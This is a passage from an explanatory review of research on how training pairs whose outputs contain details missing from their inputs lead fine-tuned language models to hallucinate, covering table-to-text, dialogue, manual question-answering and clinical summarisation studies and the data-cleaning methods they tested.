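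The same fault may affect a much newer experiment. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA on 5,000 ToTTo examples. LLaDA is an open model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The best BLEU rose from 21.96 to 24.15, but in a manual check of 30 outputs per model, the faithful share fell from 47% to 27%, and 40% of the fine-tuned model's outputs had a wrong name or other entity in place of the right one. The sample is small, and the drop amounts to six outputs, but an automatic test of whether the table supports the sentence also showed a decline when the prompt contained one example.

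Merimi and colleagues kept only the highlighted cells of each table. If that also removed the page titles, fine-tuning would have trained LLaDA to supply names that were missing from its input. One of their examples fits this explanation, since every model identified the film *Kids in Love* correctly but invented the actress. The effect also appeared without fine-tuning, when the original LLaDA was given five examples in the prompt instead of none. Its BLEU rose from 11.3 to 22.0, while its average score for support from the table fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Part of that fall may be harmless, because a model that only copied the table would score well on support and badly on BLEU.

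Large current models can do this task without fine-tuning, but they make different errors. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, compared Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model given three examples in its prompt, with T5-large, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned for the task. Both models wrote text from small sets of facts in WebNLG, a dataset whose texts closely match their facts. Annotators found an unfaithful statement in 14 of T5-large's 110 outputs and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could be due to chance. All nine of Nemotron's failures were plausible additions, compared with only three of T5-large's. Most of T5-large's other failures were garbled names or wrong relations between the right things. The models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if closely matched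 pairs teach a model not to add details but don't make it competent at the rest of the task.

WebNLG is unusual in this respect. Priyanka and colleagues cite counts for three other datasets of the same kind, GraphNarrative, EventNarrative and TEKGEN, which average between 0.62 and 0.84 "hallucinated" entities per pair. These entities are in the datasets' own texts, not in a model's output.

Finding the additions automatically is still hard. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) asked recent open models to write observations about new Wikipedia tables and had people mark the errors. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, although the table listed only the awards for *Bird*. Two standard automatic measures of whether a table supports a text had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12 with the human judgements, while a language model used as a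 judge reached 0.53.

Even with that moderate agreement, a judge can miss most errors of one kind. Priyanka and colleagues used two language models to judge the 220 outputs their annotators had checked. One judge caught all ten failed checks for garbled names and wrong relations, and the other caught eight. Together, the judges flagged only one of the twelve outputs with plausible additions. A developer who screened training pairs with such a judge would remove many of the obvious errors but could leave most of the unsupported details.

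## Answers that should rest on a supplied passage

An assistant that answers customers from a product manual has a harder task than a system that describes restaurants. Its input is a passage and the user's question, often with the conversation so far, and every fact in its reply should come from the passage. The passage is prose, so nobody can check a reply against it field by field. Users also ask about things the passage doesn't cover. The assistant should then say so, but fine-tuning will teach it to do this only if some training pairs contain such replies.

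### Conversations about a Wikipedia snippet

Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset from 2018, contains conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker, the apprentice, wants to learn about a topic, and the other, the wizard, receives a Wikipedia snippet, averaging about 27 words, to use in replies. Developers fine-tune models on the wizard's side of the conversation. However, many wizards chatted as people normally do and made little use of the snippet. One, given a snippet about the plots of time-travel stories, replied by naming a favourite Harry Potter film.

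Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, measured how often this happened. Two students with a background in linguistics sorted 200 randomly chosen wizard replies into five classes:

- Entailment: the snippet supports everything in the reply.
- Hallucination: the snippet supports nothing in the reply.
- Partial hallucination: the snippet supports only part of the reply.
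- Generic: the reply is too vague to need support, such as "Sounds good".
- Uncooperative: the snippet supports the reply, but the reply misleads the other person or ignores their message. One apprentice wrote about failing to find a job, and the wizard answered with a definition of marketing.

The study applies the word "hallucination" to text by people as well as models, and it counts unsupported opinions, feelings and experiences. "I love to surf" is a hallucination unless the snippet supports it. Such personal remarks account for 50.9% of the hallucinations in the human replies, so the overall hallucination rate is not a rate of factual errors. The remarks are still harmful as training data, because a model that learns from them will claim hobbies and memories it doesn't have.

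Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the conversations. GPT-2 is a general-purpose language model from 2019. DoHA processes the snippet and the conversation separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 that uses labels for features such as an objective tone and support from the snippet, much as Filippova's method does. The same two annotators sorted 200 replies from each model. The table gives percentages of replies, and generic replies make up the rest.

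| Source of the replies | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total with unsupported content | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 |

CTRL was the only model with less unsupported content than the human replies, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the snippet without responding to the conversation. CTRL had a smaller share of replies that were both faithful and useful than people did. Newer models can have a similar problem. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score for faithfulness. When ChatGPT-5-mini was told not to make things up, it got near-perfect faithfulness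 scores but also failed to find facts that were in the text.

### Amplification

GPT-2 and DoHA produced unsupported content more often than the people whose replies they were trained on, which Dziri and colleagues call amplification. This does not follow from the averaging argument, because a perfectly trained model would produce unsupported content at the same rate as its training data.

The evidence that the models amplify unsupported content is strong for GPT-2 and weaker for DoHA. With 200 replies in each group, GPT-2's gap of 19 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but DoHA's gap of 6.5 points could be. GPT-2 also exceeded the human rate by 15 points on each of two other datasets, CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and TopicalChat. However, the human replies came from the training data and the models' replies from the test data, so the topics and snippets differed. In a larger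 sample of 4,000 human replies, four crowd workers found unsupported content in 74.4%. Compared with that figure, DoHA would show no amplification, and GPT-2's gap would shrink to 7 points. But the crowd workers may have been stricter than the two students who judged all the models' replies.

People's replies usually mixed something from the snippet with something of their own, but two-thirds of GPT-2's replies had no support in the snippet. For example, in response to a snippet about cinematography, GPT-2 generated the claim that it had been practising photography for over 15 years.

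Dziri and colleagues suggest four causes of amplification:

- Exposure bias. During training, a model predicts each word from the human-written words before it. In use, it continues from its own words, so early errors can lead to more errors.
- Noisy examples. Training pushes the model to give a high probability to every reply in the data, including the bad ones.
- Sampling. The model may consider a faithful reply the most likely one, but random sampling can lead it elsewhere, although the price example showed that the choice of decoding rule can work in either direction.
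- Pre-training. The model may bring habits from the internet text it first learned from.

They tested none of these and left them to future work. By the averaging argument, the second cause explains imitation better than amplification.

A later experiment tested the first cause, exposure bias, though with questions that models answered from memory. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three chat models, replaced the first wrong fact in each and let the model continue from there. When the replacement was correct, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so early errors do spread. But a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being true. Exposure bias could explain how one invented detail in a reply leads to several, but not why the model invents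 the first one.

### Editing the replies

If misaligned pairs cause much of the problem, correcting them should help. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having ten trained crowd workers edit 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The workers replaced unsupported content with facts from the supplied snippet, which they had to put in their own words. They also added content to generic replies and made uncooperative ones relevant. If the snippet could not answer a question, they wrote a reply that said so and offered something from the snippet instead. In one conversation, the apprentice asked whether the wizard surfed. The wizard originally replied that it loved surfing. In the edited reply, it explained that a bot can't surf and then described what surfers do.

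The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, which often no longer made sense once the replies had been edited. Other workers checked 500 edited replies and found 94.4% faithful. Of the original replies, 20.9% were faithful and 71.4% contained hallucinations.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned T5, an older general-purpose model, separately on the original dataset and on FaithDial, which is about a third the size. Human raters judged 200 replies from each version of the model and scored cooperativeness from 1 to 4 for the faithful replies only.

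| Training data | Method | Replies with hallucinations | Cooperativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8% | 2.97 |
| Original | Loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 |
| Original | CTRL's labels | 44.2% | 1.97 |
| FaithDial | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.2% | 3.63 |
| FaithDial | Loss truncation | 24.2% | 3.59 |
| FaithDial | CTRL's labels | 20.8% | 2.55 |
| FaithDial | Contrastive training | 19.9% | 3.79 |
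| Original, then FaithDial | Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.9% | 3.59 |

Editing the pairs reduced hallucinations much more than either workaround did on the original data, and it also made the replies more cooperative. Loss truncation, which ignores the examples with the highest loss, helped on the original data but not on FaithDial. This partly tests the second proposed cause, because the method should help only if noisy examples do harm. Its benefit on the original data was limited because most replies there were faulty.

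Contrastive training, which teaches the model to distinguish a faithful reply from altered versions of it, had the lowest rate, but the differences among the FaithDial models are small for samples of this size. In the last row, a model trained first on the original conversations and then on FaithDial did no worse than one trained only on FaithDial, a useful result for anyone who already has a large noisy dataset.

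T5's results also complicate the idea that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. After training on the original data, T5 hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies, less often than the 71.4% in the data. After training on FaithDial, it hallucinated in 23.2%, about four times as often as the 5.6% in the edited replies. Different people made these judgements, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that T5 has some tendency to hallucinate that does not come from the fine-tuning pairs and that the noisy data had hidden.

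A classifier that Dziri and colleagues had trained to recognise hallucinations missed most of those that remained. It flagged only 4.3% of the FaithDial model's replies, while the raters flagged 23.2%. The classifier had been trained with unedited replies as its bad examples and edited replies as many of its good ones. It may have learned to recognise the editors' style, which the FaithDial model had learned to imitate.

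The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the editors changed several things at once. They removed invented facts and stopped the wizard from talking about itself, and about half of the hallucinations in the earlier sample were personal remarks. When the conversation turned to paramedics, one model trained on the original data claimed to be a nurse, while a FaithDial model replied that it was a bot. The raters' figures do not separate the effect of removing personal remarks from a reduction in false statements about the world.

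The improvement carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, T5 hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies after training on FaithDial, compared with 71.4% after training on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. On both datasets, the FaithDial model was slightly less cooperative.

### Questions about a television manual

Editing more than 20,000 replies by hand is expensive. A model can instead write the question-answer pairs from the passages. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Winning Big with Small Models*, using the manual for a Samsung television. They report that synthetic data beat crowdsourced data, but people wrote only the questions in the crowdsourced data, and language models wrote the answers in every version of the training data.

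The human version had 534 questions from professional annotators, each with the relevant section of the manual. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote the answers, and either the first author or GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, corrected them. For the synthetic versions, Llama-3 or GPT-4o received a section of the manual and wrote both the question and the answer. Each model produced 416 pairs, and GPT-4o corrected both sets. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each version.

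Three doctoral students in linguistics judged 100 answers from each model. Half of the test questions resembled the human training questions. The other half came from online forums, and the manual did not contain answers to most of them.

| Model | Answers with hallucinations | Appropriate "I don't know" | All good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 without fine-tuning | 13 | 24 | 75 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by hand | 14 | 21 | 69 |
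| Human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 13 | 19 | 70 |
| Synthetic pairs from GPT-4o | 9 | 22 | 78 |
| Synthetic pairs from Llama-3 | 7 | 26 | 82 |
| The same, with 100 refusals | 6 | 31 | 91 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 9 | 29 | 88 |

With only 100 answers per model, a difference such as 14 versus 7 could be due to chance. Lewis and colleagues report only one significant improvement over the original Llama-3, a rise in good answers from 75 to 91. Still, shorter answers do not explain why some models hallucinated less. Answers from the model trained on Llama-3's own pairs averaged 39 words, compared with 24 for the model whose training answers the first author had corrected.

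All of these datasets use forward synthesis, in which a model writes each answer from the passage and the question, so the study does not compare forward with backward construction. It suggests that forward synthesis is not enough by itself, because training on answers to the human questions brought no improvement over the untrained model. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the human questions were too varied and unfamiliar. They were shorter than the synthetic ones, had a more diverse vocabulary and were harder for Llama-3 to predict. Another possible reason is that a model writing a question from a passage tends to ask something the passage answers, whereas a person may ask for information the passage lacks, which forces the answering model to either decline to answer or invent details.

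The refusals in the second-to-last model address this problem directly. Lewis and colleagues took 100 of the training questions, replaced the correct section of the manual with a random one, and had Llama-3 write a new answer to each. When asked how to select "Dynamic mode", Llama-3 replied that it could not find this in the section provided. The new answers were essential because keeping the old ones would have created 100 misaligned pairs.

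### Learning from a stronger model or from itself

Training on GPT-4o's pairs led to 9 hallucinations and training on Llama-3's own pairs led to 7, which is not a significant difference. A larger automatic test with the 534 human questions also found no significant difference. Self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, thus did as well as learning from a stronger teacher model. However, it still relied partly on that teacher, because GPT-4o had corrected Llama-3's pairs as well as its own.

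Lewis and colleagues suspect that familiar wording makes up for lower quality. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They compared the Llama-3 and GPT-4o pairs for each section of the manual and built two mixtures, each with half its pairs from Llama-3 and half from GPT-4o. One mixture favoured pairs with relatively low perplexity under Llama-3, and the other favoured pairs with high perplexity. When the model was trained on the low-perplexity mixture, the manual supported 91.0% of the claims in its answers, compared with 88.3% when it was trained on the high-perplexity mixture.

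This difference is significant, but familiarity may not explain it. Lewis and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each pair given the manual section. An answer that stays close to the section is easier to predict from it, so the less surprising pairs may also have been better grounded.

A stronger teacher can do more harm when there is no passage. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, had a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model answer trivia questions from memory. They kept each model's correct answers, replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know", and trained the smaller model on one set or the other. Training on the larger model's answers led the smaller model to give an average of 125% more wrong answers to new questions than training on its own. Part of the increase came from answering more often, since it also gave 11% more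 correct answers. But after five rounds of training, 13% of the answers it attempted were wrong, compared with 6% when it was trained on its own answers. The larger model's extra knowledge works like z, the writer's hidden information. When both models are given the manual section, the teacher has much less to add from memory.

One risk of self-training is that the model learns to rely on memory instead of the passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding that fine-tuning on many answers a model already knows can have this effect, and therefore adds training examples whose passages contradict what the model remembers. The risk is probably lower for the menus of a particular television than for well-known facts, because a model is less likely to remember the menus.

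### Clean pairs for the wrong task

In the television study, the training pairs came from the task that the model would later perform. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, instead trained models on an artificial task with perfectly clean pairs, hoping that the models would hallucinate less on real tasks. They called this method SynTra.

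The model was given a list of random names and had to copy out, for example, the first five whose first name began with E. Any name not on the list was a hallucination, so a simple rule could check the outputs. Orca and Vicuna, each with 13 billion parameters, at first kept to the names on the list less than 17% of the time.

They trained each model in two ways, first by ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, and separately by leaving the model unchanged and adjusting only its system message, the standing instruction that comes before a user's prompt. To adjust the message, they added a string of numbers to it and tuned those numbers in training, rather than rewriting its words. In some versions, they also penalised the model for changing its usual responses to 50,000 unrelated reference prompts.

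Both kinds of training reduced hallucination on the list of names. The researchers then tested the models on three real tasks: answering search queries from web passages, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 judged whether each output contained anything unsupported by the input. The table gives the average percentage of outputs with unsupported content.

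| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| Whole model, names only | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| Whole model, names and reference prompts | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| System message, names only | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| System message, names and reference prompts | 18.3 | 33.4 |

Fine-tuning the whole model on names alone made both Orca and Vicuna worse on real tasks, even though the inputs fully supported every training output. Adjusting only the system message helped Orca, but it helped Vicuna only when combined with the reference prompts. Jones and colleagues chose their training settings using Orca, which may explain some of the difference.

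They suspect that the models learned accidental features of the artificial task along with the intended lesson. For instance, no correct list of names contained a line break, so a model could learn to avoid line breaks. On a real task, it might then write "The items are:" and stop. The reference prompts counteract such habits because the model must keep responding to them as before.

Vicuna's clinical reports suggest that some of the damage went beyond a stronger tendency to invent details. After whole-model training on names alone, the average number of medical terms per report that also appeared in the conversation fell from 17.6 to 0.2, and the number that did not appear there fell from 9.4 to 1.4. The reports had lost almost all their medical content, and most of the remaining terms were unsupported. By contrast, the best version of Orca's system message reduced the share of clinical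 reports with unsupported content from 47.0% to 28.6%, while the number of supported terms fell by only 1.4%.

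## Hospital summaries with facts missing from the record

Hospital archives contain clinical notes and the summaries that doctors wrote when patients went home. A developer can pair the two and fine-tune a model without paying anyone to write new text. But the doctors had also examined the patient, talked to colleagues and perhaps changed a prescription on the last morning. Even an accurate summary can therefore include details missing from the notes, which makes the pair misaligned.

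*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The database has notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but none from other wards or outpatient clinics. The doctors who wrote the summaries could also consult the missing notes and had spoken to the patients. Doctors also make mistakes. *Researchers*, an article from Healthcare Innovation, quotes a study of 100 hospital stays in which physicians' accounts were as likely as language models' to contain hallucination-type errors. The study suggests that the physicians either had new information not yet in the notes or misremembered events.

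### Labeling and cleaning 100 summaries

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing such details from training summaries makes a model invent fewer of them, in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. They used MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 331,793 notes from the same hospital. The input in each pair was the "brief hospital course", an account of the stay for medical staff, and the output was the discharge instructions, which explain the stay to the patient in plain language.

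The hospital course averages 552 words, while everything in the note before the instructions averages about 2,100. Hegselmann and colleagues used only the hospital course as input, to reduce their annotators' work and to fit the models' limits on input length. This choice increased the mismatch between input and output, because facts recorded only elsewhere in the note counted as unsupported. They acknowledge that it probably inflated their count of unsupported facts.

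Two sixth-year medical students labeled 100 of the doctors' summaries, treating the hospital course as the only source of truth about the patient. They allowed general advice, such as taking medications as prescribed. Nine of their eleven labels covered types of unsupported detail: condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, word and other. The remaining two covered contradictions of the hospital course and medically incorrect statements. The students worked separately, then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

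They found 286 "hallucinations". The paper uses this word for the doctors' text but stresses that most were not mistakes. Of these, 271 were unsupported details, 15 contradicted the hospital course and none were medically incorrect. The most common kinds were unsupported words (76), conditions (52), times (35) and medications (34). Both students had independently found only 54% of the items in the final labels, so even trained readers miss many such details.

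The researchers then made a cleaned version of the 100 summaries. They replaced each labeled detail with a useful fact from the hospital course if there was one, and otherwise deleted the detail.

### What cleaning changed

Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B, an open model, on the 100 original pairs and another on the 100 cleaned pairs. They also tested GPT-4, a leading commercial model at the time, with five original pairs, five cleaned pairs or no pairs in its prompt. Each of the five versions summarised the same 20 hospital courses, and the students labelled the summaries in shuffled order. The table gives averages per summary, with standard deviations in brackets.

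| Model and examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Medical jargon | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 (2.39) | 3.77 (1.33) | 1.05 (0.84) | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 (1.99) | 3.73 (1.45) | 1.68 (1.23) | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 (0.86) | 0.93 (0.80) | 1.07 (0.99) | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.97 (0.80) | 1.25 (1.18) | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.82 (0.61) | 0.70 (1.03) | 165 |

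Cleaning the training summaries cut Llama's hallucinations by 40% without making it omit more key facts. But the drop could be due to chance, because with such a wide spread and only 20 patients, it is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of summaries as independent. Comparing the summaries patient by patient might be more conclusive. The rise in jargon is slightly clearer, at 1.9 standard errors by the same measure. Jargon may have increased because the replacement facts came from a text written for doctors.

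The errors that could do most harm, unsupported conditions and medications, fell from 25 to 8 across the 20 summaries, while all other hallucinations fell only from 27 to 23. In one example, the hospital course of an invented patient with diabetes mentions a suggestion to increase the drug metformin but gives no dose. The model trained on original summaries told the patient to "increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day". The model trained on cleaned summaries left any change to the patient's own doctor. Both models wrongly advised continuing antibiotics at home.

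Llama produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary, close to the 2.86 in the original training summaries, as expected from the averaging argument. But the kinds of hallucination differed. The doctors included an unsupported time in about one summary in three, while the model did so only once in 20 summaries. After cleaning, the training summaries had no labeled hallucinations, but the model still produced 1.55 per summary. The students may have overlooked some unsupported details, and the model may have tended to add others on its own. The study did not test Llama without fine-tuning, which would have helped separate these causes.

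In a later experiment on the same benchmark, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and newer model, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in the model's summaries when it had only a prompt, and 57 after it was fine-tuned on summaries by doctors. Unsupported details rose from 21 to 50, while contradictions of the hospital course went from 8 to 7. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to add details but did not make it worse at reading the input. The clinicians also rated the fine-tuned model's summaries as more fluent, so a developer who looked only at the writing might have preferred them. GPT-5, a larger and more recent model, had 36 hallucinations with only a prompt, more than Llama-3.1-8B had before fine-tuning.

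### What five examples do in a prompt

Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so the averaging argument does not directly apply, but they still show the model what a summary should contain. GPT-4 produced 14 hallucinations in 20 summaries with the original examples, 8 with the cleaned ones and 9 with none. These differences are only about one standard error each, but they suggest that unsupported details in a prompt can do harm, and that clean examples may work no better than none. Without examples, GPT-4 also omitted the fewest key facts and used the least jargon.

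A team might still include examples to make the summaries resemble those the hospital already uses, but that resemblance is a poor guide to quality. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned LED, an older model, on tens of thousands of doctors' summaries. Its summaries overlapped more with the references than GPT-4's did, but the annotators rated GPT-4's significantly higher on all five criteria, including consistency with the hospital course and plain language.

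### Can a model find the unsupported facts?

Labeling took the students 12 to 18 minutes per summary, so cleaning a large dataset by hand would be expensive. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to mark the unsupported passages. They compared GPT-4 with MedCat, a program that recognises medical terms. For MedCat, they counted any term in the summary that did not appear in the hospital course as a hallucination.

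| Detector | Doctors' summaries: share found | Doctors' summaries: flags correct | Models' summaries: share found | Models' summaries: flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCat | 16.4% | 7.4% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 20.8% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% |

If GPT-4 had cleaned the training summaries, it would have left about four-fifths of the unsupported details in place, and most of its edits would have changed passages that the students had not marked. The task is hard for people too. The students' separate labels of the doctors' summaries had an F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, of 0.48 against each other. GPT-4 scored 0.20 against the final labels. It caught 47% of the contradictions in the doctors' summaries but only 14% of the unsupported conditions. The judges in Priyanka and colleagues' study also caught garbled facts but missed plausible additions.

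Chung and colleagues built a more thorough checker, VeriFact. It splits a text into statements, searches the patient's whole record for up to 50 facts relevant to each one, and uses Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether those facts support the statement. They tested it on two accounts of the hospital stay for each of 100 patients, one written by the original doctor and one by a language model given only the notes in the database. Three clinicians judged each of the 13,290 statements.

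VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements from the model's text. This figure makes VeriFact look somewhat better than it is, because most of those statements were supported and a checker that approved everything would also have scored well. On the doctors' text, agreement was about 79%, even when the checker only had to separate supported statements from all others. The clinicians also found that text harder, agreeing with one another on 73.3% of its individual claims, compared with 88.5% for the model's text. When at least one clinician called a statement "not supported", agreement fell to about a third. The results on doctors' text matter more for cleaning training data, because doctors wrote the references.

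A detector can also learn from human labels. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) ran each of Hegselmann and colleagues' labeled summaries through a language model twice, with and without the hospital course. They compared the two runs, much as Filippova did for the Wikipedia biographies, and trained a classifier on the students' labels using this comparison and hundreds of other signals from inside the model.

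Xiao and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks unsupported words above supported ones. The classifier scored 0.55 on the doctors' summaries and 0.29 on the models' summaries. Random guessing would score about 0.07 and 0.02, the shares of unsupported text in each set, and the best of eight existing methods scored 0.13 and 0.16. The result for the models' summaries may be too high because that set has five summaries of each hospital course and was split by summary, so the same hospital course could appear in both training and testing.

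Even a weak detector can improve a model if it guides revision. Seethakantha and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write a summary, used a detector to mark suspicious passages, and asked the model to rewrite them. They repeated this until the detector found nothing more or they reached a fixed limit. With a language model as the detector, hallucinations fell from 29 to 22, while rewriting without a detector left 31.

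The researchers then used the first and revised versions for preference training, which teaches a model to make the better of two outputs more likely. This reduced hallucinations to 15. Unsupported details fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8. The best version used MedCat, the detector that had done badly in the earlier study. Perhaps its flags, though often wrong, pushed the model on average towards terms that appear in the hospital course. The method also avoids training the model on details that only the doctors knew, because the model writes both versions from the hospital course alone.

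### Rewriting references when a filter leaves too few

Dropping every pair that a detector flags works only if enough pairs pass. Few pairs passed in the MIMIC-III data that Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) used in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*. The output in each pair was the brief hospital course, and the input was all the earlier notes from the stay. Even this much larger input lacked 40% of the medical entities (such as diagnoses, drugs and tests) in the hospital courses, so supplying more of the available record would not have closed the gap in Hegselmann and colleagues' pairs either.

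To test a reference sentence, Adams and colleagues found the few source sentences closest to it in meaning. They counted the reference sentence as supported if the notes contained all its medical entities and it scored at least 0.75 on an automatic measure of similarity to those source sentences. Only 41% of about a million sentences passed. A reference averages more than 23 sentences, so almost every reference had some unsupported content. Fewer than 2,000 references had no unsupported entities. Keeping references with up to 10% unsupported entities still reduced the training set from 45,000 to 6,000.

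The researchers therefore trained a model to rewrite the faulty sentences. They had no human corrections to train it on, but they had 417,318 supported sentences. These could serve as correct answers if the researchers could produce faulty versions of them.

The researchers made the faulty versions with a model trained to repair damaged sentences. During training, they deleted part of each sentence and swapped some of its medical terms for related ones, and the model learned to restore the original. To create a convincing faulty sentence, they damaged a supported sentence in the same way, hid the original terms and told the model to make one more swap than a repair would need. The model could not recover the original, so it filled the gaps with plausible alternatives.

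A second model, the reviser, received the fake and the sentences from the notes that supported the original, and learned to write the original. In some examples, a different sentence from the same patient's summary replaced the fake, so the reviser had to ignore that sentence and write from the notes. Training also lowered the probability of bad outputs, such as another fake. These training pairs are constructed backward, but that is safe here because the reviser's input also includes the notes that support the target.

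Early revisers changed too much in nearly correct sentences and too little in bad ones. Adams and colleagues therefore added settings to control how much of the wording came from the old sentence and how much from the notes. For each unsupported reference sentence, the reviser wrote ten versions with different settings, and the researchers used an automatic score to choose one. With these settings, 76.3% of the sentences in the final model's summaries followed from the notes according to an automatic test, compared with 62.5% without them.

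The researchers trained the same summarisation model on references treated in different ways. All figures in the table are percentages from automatic measures. The last column is the share of a reference's supported entities that the model's summary included.

| Treatment of the references | Unsupported entities | Sentences that follow from the notes | Supported entities included |
|---|---|---|---|
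| None | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Noise labels | 36.5 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| Loss truncation | 36.3 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Masking unsupported entities | 33.8 | 55.0 | 47.7 |
| Filtering | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Replacing bad sentences with source sentences | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewriting, close to the notes | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Rewriting, more freely worded | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Noise labels, loss truncation and masking, which had all helped on other datasets, did little here. Truncation may have failed, the paper suggests, because the model did not unlearn habits it had picked up before truncation began. Masking removed only the unsupported terms from the loss, so the model still learned to write the sentences around them. Filtering halved the unsupported entities, but the model also included slightly less of what it should. Rewriting improved both measures and did better than copying sentences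 from the notes, which filled summaries with note titles and long lists of readings.

The automatic scores probably exaggerate the advantage of rewriting over filtering, because the researchers used the same entity matching to decide which references needed rewriting. A clinician who rated summaries for ten patients from 1 to 5 saw a smaller difference. The average score for consistency with the notes was 1.5 for the model trained on original references, 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with freely worded rewriting. Rewriting scored lowest for coherence, at 2.7, compared with 3.5 for the original references and 3.3 for filtering. The reviser handles one sentence at a time, so a revised reference can lose the usual order of illness, diagnosis and treatment.

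Entity matching can miss a false statement about something that appears in the notes, as one of the paper's examples shows. A doctor had written that a patient received cough medicine, which the notes did not mention. The reviser replaced this with a statement that she was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she arrived on the ward. The notes mention BiPAP, but they record that staff had taken her off it before the transfer. The revision replaced a detail that may well have been true with one that the notes contradict, and the paper presents the new detail as supported.

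Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, fine-tuned two newer language models, Mistral and Zephyr, on a large set of hospital stays and found them still highly prone to inventing medical entities. This time the remedy changed how the model wrote. A separate classifier marked the important entities in the notes, and the summarising model had to list the marked entities it would use before writing each sentence. Its summaries became more faithful and covered more of the important facts.

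## Doctor-patient conversations generated backwards from clinical notes

The doctors who wrote hospital summaries knew things that the records lacked. Synthetic data can teach a model that writes notes from recorded clinic visits the same habit of adding details, even if no doctor wrote any of the data. Clinics write a note for almost every visit but rarely record what people said, and privacy rules keep most recordings from researchers. ACI-BENCH, a public collection from 2023, has only 207 conversations with matching notes, and *MedSynth* describes even those as role-play between medical experts and lay people. A developer who wants thousands of pairs can take existing notes and ask a language model to invent the conversation behind each one. The invented conversation is then the training input, and the note is the output.

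### A dose that nobody says aloud

Suppose a note reads "Blood pressure 152/94. Start lisinopril 10 mg once daily. Return in four weeks." A model turns this into a conversation in which the doctor reads out the blood pressure, suggests taking a tablet called lisinopril once a day, and asks the patient to come back in four weeks. The conversation is accurate and sounds natural, since a doctor may well choose the strength on a screen without mentioning it. But the "10 mg" appears only in the note, which is the output in the training pair.

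After "Start lisinopril", fine-tuning rewards the note-writing model for writing "10 mg", which nothing in the conversation supports. If thousands of conversations omit the dose, the model learns typical doses, just as the restaurant model learned typical prices. If half of the notes have 10 mg, 30% have 5 mg and 20% have 20 mg, a model that always picks the most likely dose will write 10 mg for everyone. When a doctor starts a frail patient on 5 mg, enters the dose on the screen but says only the drug's name aloud, the model will still write 10 mg. If new patients receive the same mix of doses, the model will be wrong for half of them, or for 62% if it samples doses in proportion to their frequency in the notes.

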